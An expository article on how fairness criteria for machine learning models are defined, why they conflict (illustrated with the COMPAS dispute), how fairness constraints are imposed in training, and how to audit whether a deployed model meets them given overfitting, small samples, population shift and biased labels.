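# Justifying the fairness criteria chosen for machine learning models

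## Fairness criteria and why choosing one needs reasons

Banks, employers, courts and public agencies use machine learning models to help decide whom to lend to, whom to interview, whom to release before trial and whose benefit claim to investigate. A fairness criterion is a condition that such a model's outputs must meet to count as fair under one definition, such as making errors about men and women equally often. A fairness metric is a number that measures how far the model is from meeting the criterion. If developers build the criterion into training, as a limit the model should respect while it learns to predict, it becomes a fairness constraint. Real data almost never show exact equality, so anyone who applies a criterion also needs a tolerance, the largest gap between groups they will accept. Under the four-fifths rule, a well-known tolerance in American employment law, a selection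 rate below 80% of the most-favored group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact (*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, 2026).

Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness criteria, and arguments over how to define fairness began decades before the current debate about machine learning. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers working on educational and employment tests proposed several definitions of a fair test and showed that they cannot all hold at once. Smola and Smola (2026) trace this history to the present in *The Pokémon Theorem*. The same conflict between definitions arose in 2016, in a dispute over a risk score that American courts were using. Because a model cannot meet every criterion, someone has to choose among them, and mathematics alone does not determine which to choose.

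### The main criteria

A model that flags people computes a score for each person from what an organization knows about them, and flags everyone whose score passes a threshold. Later the organization learns who had the outcome the model was predicting, such as defaulting, reoffending or filing an incorrect claim. Each person then falls into one of the four cells of a confusion matrix. True positives (TP) had the outcome and were flagged. False positives (FP) were flagged but didn't have the outcome. False negatives (FN) had the outcome but weren't flagged, and true negatives (TN) neither had the outcome nor were flagged. A flag can help or harm the person who gets it. In hiring, it may lead to an interview, so a false negative can deny someone an opportunity, whereas in fraud detection a false positive harms the person flagged. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *Classification*, a chapter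 of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, call this reversal a frequent source of confusion.

To test most criteria, an auditor fills in a separate matrix for each protected group. Members of a protected group share a characteristic, such as race, sex, religion or disability, that anti-discrimination law covers because people have been treated unjustifiably for it in the past.

Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each. In group A, 400 people have the outcome (a base rate of 40%), and in group B, 200 do (20%). In each group, the model flags 80% of the people who have the outcome, and 80% of its flags are correct. Group A therefore has 320 true positives, 80 false positives, 80 false negatives and 520 true negatives. The counts for group B, in the same order, are 160, 40, 40 and 760.

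| Metric | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / everyone in the group | 40% | 20% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 13.3% | 5% |
| False positive share | FP / everyone in the group | 8% | 4% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 80% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP), or 1 − PPV | 20% | 20% |

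Each row gives a fairness criterion if we require its figure to be the same in both groups. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires the model to flag the same share of each group. Predictive parity requires equal positive predictive values, or equivalently, equal false discovery rates. Equal error rates, which many papers call equalized odds or separation, requires both the true positive rate and the false positive rate to match. The model in the example meets predictive parity and has equal true positive rates, but it fails the other criteria.

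Three of the metrics count the same wrongly flagged people and differ only in what they divide by. The 80 false positives in group A are 13.3% of the people in the group without the outcome (the false positive rate), 8% of the whole group (the false positive share) and 20% of those flagged (the false discovery rate). A person who has done nothing wrong will care about the false positive rate, since it is the chance that the model flags someone like them. The false discovery rate is more useful to an investigator opening a file. The false positive share is rarer in the literature. According to a 2025 analysis by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, Amsterdam chose it for a model that selected welfare applications for investigation, because the city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

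Calibration applies to the score, before anyone sets a threshold. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines it as the requirement that people with the same score have the same likelihood of the outcome whatever their group. In symbols, with S for the score and Y = 1 for having the outcome, P(Y = 1 | S = s, group A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, group B) for every score s. A stricter version also requires this likelihood to equal the score, so that in each group 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 have the outcome. Barocas and colleagues prove that scores meeting the looser version can be made to meet the stricter one just by relabeling them. They also report that ordinary training tends to produce approximate calibration without intervention, as long as the model can detect group membership from its data. Requiring calibration may therefore change very little. A calibrated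 score can still fail predictive parity once someone applies a threshold, because the scores above the threshold may be distributed differently in the two groups.

Two further criteria apply to individuals. Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2012, requires that similar people receive similar predictions, but it doesn't specify what makes two people similar. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same prediction if they had belonged to another group. Applying this criterion requires a causal model of everything that group membership affects.

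The criteria also differ in the data they need. An auditor can check statistical parity from the flags alone. Error rates, predictive parity and calibration require the true outcomes, which organizations often lack or record badly.

### Why the criteria conflict

The gap between 13.3% and 5% in the example follows from the other figures, and a short derivation shows how. Let p be the base rate in a group of n people. Then pn people have the outcome, and the model correctly flags TPR × pn of them. A fraction PPV of all flags is correct, so for every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. The number of false positives is therefore TPR × pn × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)n people who do not have the outcome gives

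FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

This is Chouldechova's identity, with TPR in place of one minus the false negative rate. When PPV and TPR are the same in both groups, only the first factor can differ, and it depends only on the base rate. It is 0.667 for group A and 0.25 for group B, a ratio of 2.67, which is also the ratio of their false positive rates, 13.3% and 5%.

Better training cannot close the gap in false positive rates while the other two figures stay equal across the groups and below 100%. The developers could raise group B's false positive rate to 13.3% and still find 80% of the people there who have the outcome, but the model would then wrongly flag about 107 people in group B instead of 40, and the share of correct flags there would drop to 60%. Or they could lower group A's false positive rate to 5% and keep 80% of flags correct, but the model would then find only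 30% of the people in group A who have the outcome.

For a yes-or-no outcome and unequal base rates, the conflicts and their exceptions are these:

- Statistical parity and equal error rates hold together only if the true positive rate equals the false positive rate, which makes the flag worthless as a prediction.
- Equal error rates and predictive parity hold together only if the model makes no false positives, or in the useless case where it makes no true ones. If people without a flag must also be equally likely to lack the outcome in each group, only perfect prediction will do.
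- Calibration in the strict sense and equal average scores, both among people who have the outcome and among those who do not, hold together only under perfect prediction. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved this one.
- Calibration and statistical parity of the scores never hold together. Strict calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, while parity makes the averages equal to each other. The looser version fails too, since relabeling the scores turns it into the strict one.

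Statistical parity and equal error rates conflict when groups have different base rates, unless the model's true positive rate (TPR) equals its false positive rate (FPR). The share of a group that is flagged is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate, so with equal error rates the two groups' shares differ by the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR). *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank that preselects mortgage applicants from two groups, of whom 33% and 10% would repay on time. The bank preselects 30% of the good payers and 30% of the bad payers in each group, and therefore 30% of each group overall. Both criteria hold exactly, but the selection is no better than a random draw. The three researchers, who work for the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, want auditors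 to compare base rates before relying on statistical parity, which many legal and professional frameworks have adopted because it needs no outcome data.

A model can still meet some criteria together. Once a group's base rate is known, two more numbers determine its whole confusion matrix, so a model can often match two measures across groups, but those two and the base rates then determine the rest. If the model in the example flagged 200 people in each group and was right about 160 of them, it would meet statistical parity and predictive parity and would wrongly flag the same share of each group. But it would find 80% of the people with the outcome in group B and only 40% in group A. Barocas and colleagues note that a calibrated score is compatible with equal error rates for the flags made from it. In general, though, an organization can get both only by setting different thresholds for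 different groups, which many people object to.

The theorems also don't imply that improving a model on one criterion always makes it worse on another. They only rule out closing the gaps on every criterion, so a poor model with wide gaps on every metric can still improve on all of them at once. Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict when it compares the situation to a game of whack-a-mole in which every improvement makes something else worse.

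Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a model can approximately meet their three conditions only if base rates are close or prediction is nearly perfect. Hiding group membership from the model does not avoid the impossibility results either. Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ, features stripped of all information about group membership, both overall and among people with the same outcome, carry no predictive information. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) derives related conflicts for models that learn from data stripped of group information. Base rates can also change, because people may change their behavior in response to how a model classifies them. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models this response but does not overturn the impossibility results.

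### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a tool made by the company Northpointe, scores a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and looked up who had been arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the confusion matrices for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants, counting a score of 5 or more as higher risk.

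ProPublica based its case on error rates. Of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 805 as higher risk, a false positive rate of 44.9%. The rate for white defendants was 23.5% (349 of 1,488). White defendants had a higher false negative rate. COMPAS had rated 48% of the white defendants who were arrested again as low risk, compared with 28% of the Black defendants who were arrested again.

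Northpointe answered ProPublica by appealing to predictive parity. Among defendants whom COMPAS rated as higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again, so the rating meant about the same for both groups. Other critics of ProPublica showed that the score was well calibrated. Northpointe called the gap in error rates a natural consequence of applying an unbiased scoring rule to groups with different score distributions.

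Both sides cited a real criterion, and ProPublica's own confusion matrices support both claims. The base rates in those data were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. By the identity, if COMPAS had had the same positive predictive value and true positive rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, the difference in base rates alone would still have produced a large gap in false positive rates, with 27.5% for white defendants and 44.9% for Black defendants.

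In its published reply, ProPublica accepted Northpointe's point about base rates as true but incomplete. It argued that the score looks different to a defendant than to a judge, and quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. ProPublica also mistakenly described the 45% and 23% as shares of higher-risk defendants whom COMPAS misclassified, when they are shares of the defendants who had no new arrest. Among those rated higher risk, the ratings proved wrong for 37% of Black and 41% of white defendants, so white defendants fared slightly worse on that measure.

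*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a data processing error had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorts positive predictive values, the kind of figure Northpointe relied on, but barely affects false positive rates. The choice of criterion therefore also determines which errors in the data matter.

None of this determines which criterion a court should care about. Chouldechova describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and considers a simple policy in which a high-risk rating brings the maximum penalty and a low-risk rating the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups is then the gap in false positive rates times the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. If the maximum were a year longer than the minimum, the gap that ProPublica found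 would give Black defendants who did not reoffend penalties about two and a half months longer, on average, than their white counterparts. If a high-risk rating brought support instead, as some programs intend, the same gap would give them more support. The argument for equalizing false positive rates therefore depends on what a high-risk rating leads to, even when the confusion matrices are identical.

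### Four claims in the word "fair"

When developers train a model under a fairness constraint and then call its outputs fair, they may mean any of four things:

1. They imposed a constraint in training.
2. The criterion holds for the people whom the model is now judging.
3. The criterion suits this decision.
4. The decisions are fair.

Each claim needs its own support. Code and training records can show that developers imposed a constraint. Showing that the model meets the criterion now requires recent data on the people it makes decisions about, including their true outcomes for most criteria. It also requires statistical analysis, because a gap measured in a small group may be noise. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) tries to correct this weakness in standard audits. Amsterdam's developers adjusted their training data until applicants with Western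 and non-Western nationalities had almost the same false positive share in tests. Lighthouse Reports found that when the city then used the model on incoming applications, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the original bias.

A model can also satisfy a criterion without being constrained to, as often happens with calibration. Northpointe could show that predictive parity roughly held in Broward County, but more data of the same kind would not have settled whether courts should require it of a risk score. An argument about that has to address what happens to people flagged as high risk, whom each kind of error harms, and what the affected people could reasonably object to.

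Satisfying a well-chosen criterion does not settle whether the decisions are fair, because the criterion covers only the quantity it compares. The recorded outcome may itself be skewed, officials may act on flags unevenly, and people may have no way to contest a decision. Adding more criteria does not settle the question either. Smola and Smola prove that whenever the data of two groups differ at all, a model can satisfy every criterion on a finite checklist and still violate one that is not on it. This result is weaker than it sounds, since the violated criterion may concern a statistical difference that nobody has reason to mind. Deciding which differences matter takes moral argument, which a longer checklist does not supply.

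## Checking what training under a fairness constraint has achieved

Whether a model trained under a fairness constraint meets the fairness criterion once deployed depends on what the constraint limited, which data it applied to, and how closely those data resemble the people the model is now used to assess.

### Three ways to impose a constraint

Before training, developers can change how much each example counts. In the worked example from the previous section, 400 people in group A and 200 in group B have the outcome. Counting each of the 200 twice gives the two groups' positives (the people who have the outcome) the same total weight. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) applies this idea to boosting, a method that combines many simple classifiers, and limits the difference in total weight between the two groups' positives. This limit applies only to the weights of the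 training examples. Developers who reweight, as Amsterdam's did, hope that balanced weights will lead to balanced predictions, but they have no formal guarantee of this.

During training, developers can limit the gap itself. A model learns by adjusting its parameters, written θ, to reduce a loss g₀(θ) that measures its prediction errors. Suppose the criterion is equal true positive rates with a tolerance of 2 percentage points. The developers add two conditions:

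g₁(θ) = TPR(A) − TPR(B) − 0.02 ≤ 0

g₂(θ) = TPR(B) − TPR(A) − 0.02 ≤ 0

The standard method combines the loss and the conditions in one function, the Lagrangian:

L(θ, λ) = g₀(θ) + λ₁g₁(θ) + λ₂g₂(θ)

Each λ is a multiplier, which works as a price on violating its condition. The multipliers start at zero and cannot go below it. Training then alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the multipliers fixed and move the parameters in the direction that lowers L: θ ← θ − a∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of L with respect to θ and a is a step size.
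2. Keep the parameters fixed, measure the gap, and adjust each price by the size of the violation: λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + b·gᵢ(θ)), where b is another step size.

If group A's true positive rate is 10 points above group B's, then g₁ is 0.08, and with b = 1 the first multiplier rises from 0 to 0.08. It keeps rising each round until the penalty for the gap outweighs the accuracy lost by closing it. Once the gap is below 2 points, g₁ is negative and the multiplier falls.

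A penalty is the simpler version, in which the developers decide in advance how much weight the gap gets in training and accept whatever gap results. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, prefer constraints because a constraint keeps its meaning however many others the developers add, while penalties can interact in unexpected ways. Constraints are also easier to justify to outsiders, who can argue about whether a 2-point gap is acceptable but hardly about whether a penalty weight should be 0.3.

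For neural networks, the alternating steps may cycle among several models and never settle on one. Cotter and colleagues therefore prove their guarantee for a random mixture of models saved during training. The system draws one of these models at random for each person, and the constraint nearly holds on average over the draws. They show that the mixture needs at most one more model than there are constraints. Two identical applicants could still get different decisions, which many organizations would find hard to defend. An organization that deploys a single model instead gives up the guarantee. The proof also assumes an ideal optimizer, which ordinary training only approximates.

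After training, developers can give both groups a true positive rate of, say, 80% by setting each group's threshold so that 80% of the people in that group who had the outcome score above it. Matching false positive rates as well usually requires randomizing some decisions. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier method by Woodworth and colleagues, which trains a model on one data set and then fits a small correction on another to equalize error rates. The correction involves only a few numbers, so its guarantee does not weaken as the model gets more complex.

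For statistical parity, the second data set does not need to include outcomes. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) adjusts the predictions of an already trained model and proves a limit on the remaining violation that depends only on the unlabeled sample, not on how good the original model was. Group-specific adjustment requires the organization to know each person's group when it makes a decision. Constraints imposed during training can avoid this, since the developers need group membership only while the model learns.

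| Technique | What developers control | Where the control applies |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | The weight of each group's examples | Training data, but not the predictions |
| Penalty | The price of a gap, but not its size | Training data |
| Constraint | The size of the gap, if training succeeds | Training data, or separate validation data |
| Threshold adjustment | The size of the gap | The data used to set the thresholds |

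### Stand-ins for the criterion

The first of the two alternating steps needs a gradient, but a true positive rate doesn't have a useful one. The rate depends on how many people score above a threshold, and a tiny change in the parameters usually moves nobody across it, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Developers therefore replace the count with a smooth function, and the model may satisfy the constraint on that function without satisfying the fairness criterion.

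Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, wanted classifiers to satisfy the four-fifths rule. As a proxy, they limited the covariance between group membership and a person's signed distance from the decision boundary, which is positive for people the model selects. Zero covariance means that the two groups have the same average distance, but their selection rates can still differ. If the distances of four people in one group are 3, −1, −1 and −1, and those of four people in the other are 1, 1, 1 and −3, both averages are zero, yet the model selects 25% of the first group and 75% of the second. Zafar and colleagues also state that equal selection rates bring the covariance close to zero in a large sample. This isn't generally true, because people above the boundary may lie much further from it in one group than in the other.

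Cotter and colleagues use the smooth stand-in only where they need a gradient. The second step only requires measuring the gap, so there they use the real count, and the penalties respond to actual violations. They compared this approach on seven data sets with the common practice of using the stand-in in both steps. On the COMPAS data, one model trained with the stand-in throughout violated its constraint by 12.8 points on the training data, more than the 11.5 points for a model trained without a constraint. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, another such model satisfied statistical parity perfectly but was useless because it predicted the more common answer for every customer.

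A badly worded constraint can have the same effect even without a stand-in. If developers require each group's false positive rate to stay below 125% of the overall rate, training can loosen the limit by raising the overall rate. Cotter and colleagues recommend a fixed margin in percentage points instead. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) reports that stand-ins remain the dominant approach, and examines when minimizing smooth versions of both the error and the fairness violation produces the classifier the original problem called for. An auditor can detect a poor stand-in without settling that question, by computing the criterion itself from the model's final decisions.

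### Overfitting the constraint

A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training data that do not carry over to new cases. Large neural networks can classify every training example correctly. The true positive rate is then 100% and the false positive rate 0% in every group, so the constraint has nothing left to correct, even though error rates may still differ between groups on new people. In *FIFA*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained networks on celebrity photographs and found that the gap between training and test data was more than ten times as large for equalized odds as for classification error. They attribute this partly to small subgroups, and propose keeping the decision boundary further from the rarer ones.

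Simpler models can overfit a constraint too. In the tests by Cotter and colleagues, constraints reduced violations on new data in six of the seven data sets. The exception was Adult, a set of census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The constraint required the true positive rate of each of four groups (Black, white, female and male) to be at least 95% of the overall rate. It reduced the largest shortfall from 8.0 points to 1.8 on the training data, and the shortfall was 0.2 on the validation data, but on the test data it stayed at 5.6. The researchers point to the small number of Black people with high incomes: 345 in the training data, 42 in the validation data and 179 in the test data.

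This failure occurred in one of twelve variants of the method, on one split of the data. The other eleven fell short by less on the test data, at most 2.9 points. But a similar problem appeared in a Google data set for matching business records, where the developers set separate requirements for 16 countries, some with little data. The main variant met every requirement in training but missed one by 9.0 points in the test. In filtering search results, with nearly 1.3 million training examples, the violation rose only from 0 in training to 1.3 points in the test.

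In their companion paper on generalization, Cotter and colleagues tried to prevent overfitting by using two data sets. They fitted the model's parameters on the first and adjusted the multipliers according to violations on the second. Because they tuned only the multipliers on the second data set, one per constraint, the model has little opportunity to overfit it. They proved a limit on how far violations on the second data set can differ from those on new data. The limit does not depend on the model's complexity, but it assumes that all the data come from the same population.

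They then ran simplified versions of the method, which the proof does not cover, 100 times on each of four data sets. The table gives the average largest violation in percentage points for one of these versions. A negative number means that the constraint was met with some margin.

| Data set | No constraint, new data | One data set: in training → new data | Two data sets: in validation → new data | Error rate on new data: one → two |
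|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 30.0 | 0 → 2.2 | 0 → −0.8 | 17.3% → 19.9% |
| Business records | 27.8 | 2.6 → 7.3 | 4.0 → 7.2 | 22.2% → 22.1% |
| Adult | 7.5 | 0 → 1.1 | 0 → 0.5 | 15.6% → 16.9% |
| COMPAS | 4.6 | −0.5 → 3.8 | −0.3 → 0.4 | 35.3% → 37.8% |

The COMPAS row shows how misleading the training figures can be. With a single data set, the constraint appeared to be met by a margin of half a point, but on new people it removed less than a fifth of the original violation. Splitting the data fixed most of this problem but lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, because only half as many examples were available for fitting the parameters.

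Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) got worse results with large networks in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*. One of their tasks was to detect five conditions in chest X-rays. They measured fairness as the difference between men and women in AUC, the chance that the model scores a patient with the condition above one without it. Averaged over the five conditions, an ordinary network had a gap of 0.002 on the training data and 0.047 on the test data. A penalty meant to equalize error rates left the training gap at 0.002 and raised the test gap to 0.087. They also applied three penalties to a holdout set, data kept out of ordinary training, and all three gave a larger test gap than no penalty, between 0.054 and 0.091.

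The researchers attribute this to overfitting, but the X-ray results allow other explanations. The test set had only 234 images, labeled by radiologists. On the validation set of about 45,000 images, every method's average gap was between 0.005 and 0.011, including methods that applied the penalty only to the training data. If overfitting were the main cause, it should have shown up in the larger set too. Sampling error on 234 images, or some difference between the two sets, may account for much of the jump. The penalties were also poor proxies for the AUC gap, as the researchers note. Applying them to the holdout set slightly widened the gap on that same set.

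Their face recognition results are more convincing. An ordinary network recognized men more accurately than women, so they trained another to separate women's faces more sharply. On new photographs of people already in the training data, the gap fell from 6.3 to 1.4 percentage points, which would have looked like a success if this had been the only test. But on photographs of 1,000 people who were not in the training data, the gap rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points, and accuracy for women fell from 90.7% to 85.7%.

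In face recognition, too, training with a penalty computed on a holdout set widened the gap on new people. This is consistent with the success of the two-data-set method because the two procedures use the extra data differently. Cotter and colleagues use it to set a handful of multipliers, whereas a holdout penalty can shape all of a network's parameters, in which case the holdout set effectively becomes training data.

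Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, measured the effect more systematically, with 1,050 training runs for each data point. On COMPAS, every method they tried had a larger gap on new data than in training, including ordinary training with no fairness term. For some fairness methods, this increase was twice as large as for ordinary training. More training data often helped. For a method that penalizes the difference in average predictions between men and women, the gap on new data fell from 5.6 points with 250 training examples to 2.6 points with 2,500.

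They also proved a limit on the expected difference between the training gap and the gap on new data. For statistical parity, this limit grows with 1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2), where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two groups. With 1,000 people split 900 to 100, this term is 2.7 times as large as with an even split. The result suggested drawing half of each training batch from each group. With 2,500 examples, this cut the gap from 2.6 points to 0.3 for the method just described. For another method it cut the gap only from 13.6 points to 12.6, so their summary that balancing reduces gaps by an order of magnitude is too generous.

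Theoretical work in 2026 has produced conditions under which fairness measured in training also holds on new data. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) shows that a statistical parity gap measured on training data reliably estimates the gap in the population only if the model has not adapted too closely to those data and neither group is extremely small. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) derives upper limits on unfairness for unseen data. Developers can compute these limits from the data they have and minimize them directly during training. The limits are useful when fresh data are scarce, but they too apply only to new people from the same population.

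### Sampling error in small groups

Even a perfectly fresh test set gives only an estimate. If a model finds a share p of the n people in a group who have the outcome, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a true positive rate, n is the number of positives in the group, not the size of the whole group. At an observed rate of 80%, the margin is 12 points either way with the 42 positives in the Adult validation data, and 6 points with the 179 in the test data. A margin of 2 points requires about 1,540 positives, which means following up about 7,700 people if the group's base rate is 20%.

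Margins this wide make a simple pass-or-fail verdict unreliable. Suppose the tolerance is 5 points, and the other group is so large that its true positive rate, 80%, is known almost exactly. The table shows how often an auditor who looks only at the observed gap would reach the wrong verdict.

| Positives in the small group | Margin at 80% | Model with equal rates fails | Model with a 10-point gap passes |
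|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | ±12 points | 44% | 23% |
| 179 | ±6 points | 9% | 7% |
| 1,540 | ±2 points | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Given these margins, the Adult result of a 5.6-point shortfall among 179 people is compatible with anything from no shortfall to one of more than 11 points, if the true positive rate was near 80%. At rates nearer 50%, the margin is wider. The test therefore does not prove that the constraint achieved nothing. The figure of 0.2 points on the validation data came from only 42 people, so it did not prove that the constraint had worked either.

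One response is to build sampling error into the metric. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) counts only the part of a subgroup's gap that exceeds a threshold based on the gap's standard error. This stops training from fitting noise in tiny groups, but it also gives those groups the least protection, because in a group with 42 positives a gap of 12 points could count as zero. Since finding no gap in a small group is weak evidence that none exists, an auditor who uses such a metric should report separately how large a gap it could have missed.

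### When the population changes

All these guarantees and margins assume that the people in the data and the people the model is applied to come from the same population. Organizations often train models on old cases, but applicants, rules and the economy change over time.

A change in base rates alone can make a model violate some fairness criteria. In the previous section's example, 80% of flags are correct in both groups. Suppose group B's base rate rises from 20% to 30% while its true and false positive rates stay at 80% and 5%. The same model now flags 27.5% of group B, and 87% of those flags are correct, compared with 80% in group A, so predictive parity no longer holds.

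Error rates can change as well, because each is an average over different kinds of people. Suppose a model finds 90% of the incorrect claims filed by employees and 50% of those filed by self-employed people. If employees file three quarters of a group's incorrect claims, the group's true positive rate is 80%. If their share falls to half, the rate falls to 70%, even though the model treats each kind of claim as before. A threshold that developers set to reach 80% on last year's data would now miss that target by 10 percentage points. Bias does change in practice, and in Amsterdam's model it reversed between testing and use.

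Developers can also enforce a constraint while the model is in use. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) adds a final layer to a network that corrects its outputs as new cases arrive in batches. Individual batches may exceed the limit, but the average violation, weighted by batch size, converges to within the tolerance. This long-run guarantee does not help people in a batch that exceeds the limit, even if later batches meet it. For classification, the layer also uses expected values as stand-ins for the usual fairness criteria. Criteria that depend on outcomes are harder to enforce this way, because an organization may not learn for months or years who defaulted or reoffended.

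### A checking procedure

A check that could support the claim "this model meets the criterion" has five steps.

1. Fix the criterion, the groups, the tolerance and the rule for passing before anyone sees the results. Otherwise it is easy to settle on a tolerance that the model happens to meet. The plan should also state how many positives each group needs. If the other group has 2,000 positives and both rates are near 80%, confirming that a gap is within 5 points takes at least 280 positives in the smaller group, and more unless the observed gap is exactly zero.

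2. Collect fresh data from recent cases. Data that helped set parameters, multipliers or thresholds, or helped choose among candidate models, do not count as fresh. All records about one person should stay on the same side of the split, as the face recognition results show. For error rates, the organization also needs outcomes for people whom the model did not flag. If it investigates only flagged people, it never learns whom the model missed, so it should investigate a random sample of the others too.

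3. Report the counts for each group, with an interval for each rate and for each gap. Suppose the model finds 1,600 of 2,000 positives in one group and 143 of 179 in the other. The rates are 80.0% and 79.9%, a nearly perfect match, but the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −6.0 to 6.2 points. In very small groups the simple formula is rough, and a Wilson interval, which behaves better with small counts, is preferable. For 34 positives found out of 42, it runs from 67% to 90%.

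4. Compare the whole interval with the tolerance. The model passes if the interval lies entirely within the tolerance and fails if it lies entirely outside. Anything else is inconclusive, including the near-perfect match above if the tolerance is 5 points. The organization then has to collect more data or say openly that it doesn't know. With many groups, some gaps will look large by chance, so the auditor should widen the intervals to allow for the number of comparisons. If developers change the model after a failure, the next check needs new data, since the old test set has now influenced the design.

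5. Repeat the check while the model is in use, on a fixed schedule and whenever the model, its threshold, the rules or the mix of applicants changes. The organization can track flag rates and the makeup of each group immediately, and error rates as outcomes come in. It should decide in advance what result would make it suspend the model, and who has the authority to do so.

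## How a model can meet its criterion and still treat people unfairly

Some companies look no further once a model comfortably meets its fairness criterion on new data. In 2019 Pymetrics, which sells hiring software, advertised its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" based on statistical parity alone. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) cites this case and warns that a company can carry on as before and present one parity metric as a certificate of fairness. Simple arithmetic shows several ways a model can satisfy such a metric and still treat people unfairly.

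### Labels that record past prejudice

Most criteria compare a model's output with recorded outcomes, and prejudice can distort the records. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job that 400 people in each group would do well. Managers labeled all 400 of those men as good but only 200 of the women, because they underrated women who had worked part-time. A model trained on these labels selects 80% of the people labeled good and 5% of everyone else in each group. It therefore selects only 10 of the 200 good women the managers overlooked, the same rate as for unsuitable applicants.

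| Applicants selected | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Of those labeled good | 320 of 400 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Of those labeled not good | 30 of 600 (5%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Of those who really are good | 320 of 400 (80%) | 170 of 400 (42.5%) |

The model's error rates, measured against the managers' labels, are exactly equal for men and women, yet a good female applicant is about half as likely to be selected as a good male applicant. If the same managers label next year's applicants, the new data will appear to confirm the wrong error rates.

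*Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, describes a widely used American algorithm that allocated extra care by predicting health costs as a stand-in for health needs. Because American health care spends less on patients of color, they got lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. The report also describes how staff at DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, picked students with a non-European migration background for home visits six times as often as students of Dutch or European origin. A model trained on those choices would learn to select students the same way.

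*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) distinguishes three easily confused defects in the records used as labels. A record may be false. It may be accurate but measure something other than what was intended, as arrest records reflect police surveillance as well as offending. Or the records may cover only some people, as when employers see job performance only for those they hired. Predicting the labels more accurately does not correct the second or third defect.

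More data of the same kind would not help either. If o stands for everything on record and z for the hidden quality, the data determine the distribution p(o) but not q(z | o), the link between the two. The hiring records above are equally consistent with managers who overlooked 200 good women and managers who overlooked nobody. Distinguishing these cases requires outside evidence, such as a second assessment of a sample by people who cannot see the first. Weerts's interviewees report that repeating an investigation with different caseworkers is sometimes impractical, so many organizations will have to justify their labels without such evidence.

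### Subgroups inside balanced groups

An auditor who compares men with women, and then citizens with non-citizens, can find perfect balance both times and still miss a large disparity. Suppose each cell of this table covers 100 people who have done nothing wrong:

| Wrongly flagged | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 2 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 10% |
| Non-citizens | 18 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 10% |
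| All | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A model can have a false positive rate of 10% for men, women, citizens and non-citizens, yet wrongly flag non-citizen men nine times as often as citizen men. Kearns and colleagues named this problem fairness gerrymandering in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), after the drawing of electoral districts to favor one party. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018) points out that it can arise without any bad intent. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common methods such as reweighting and threshold adjustment often satisfy the fairness constraint for each group but leave substantial violations where groups overlap.

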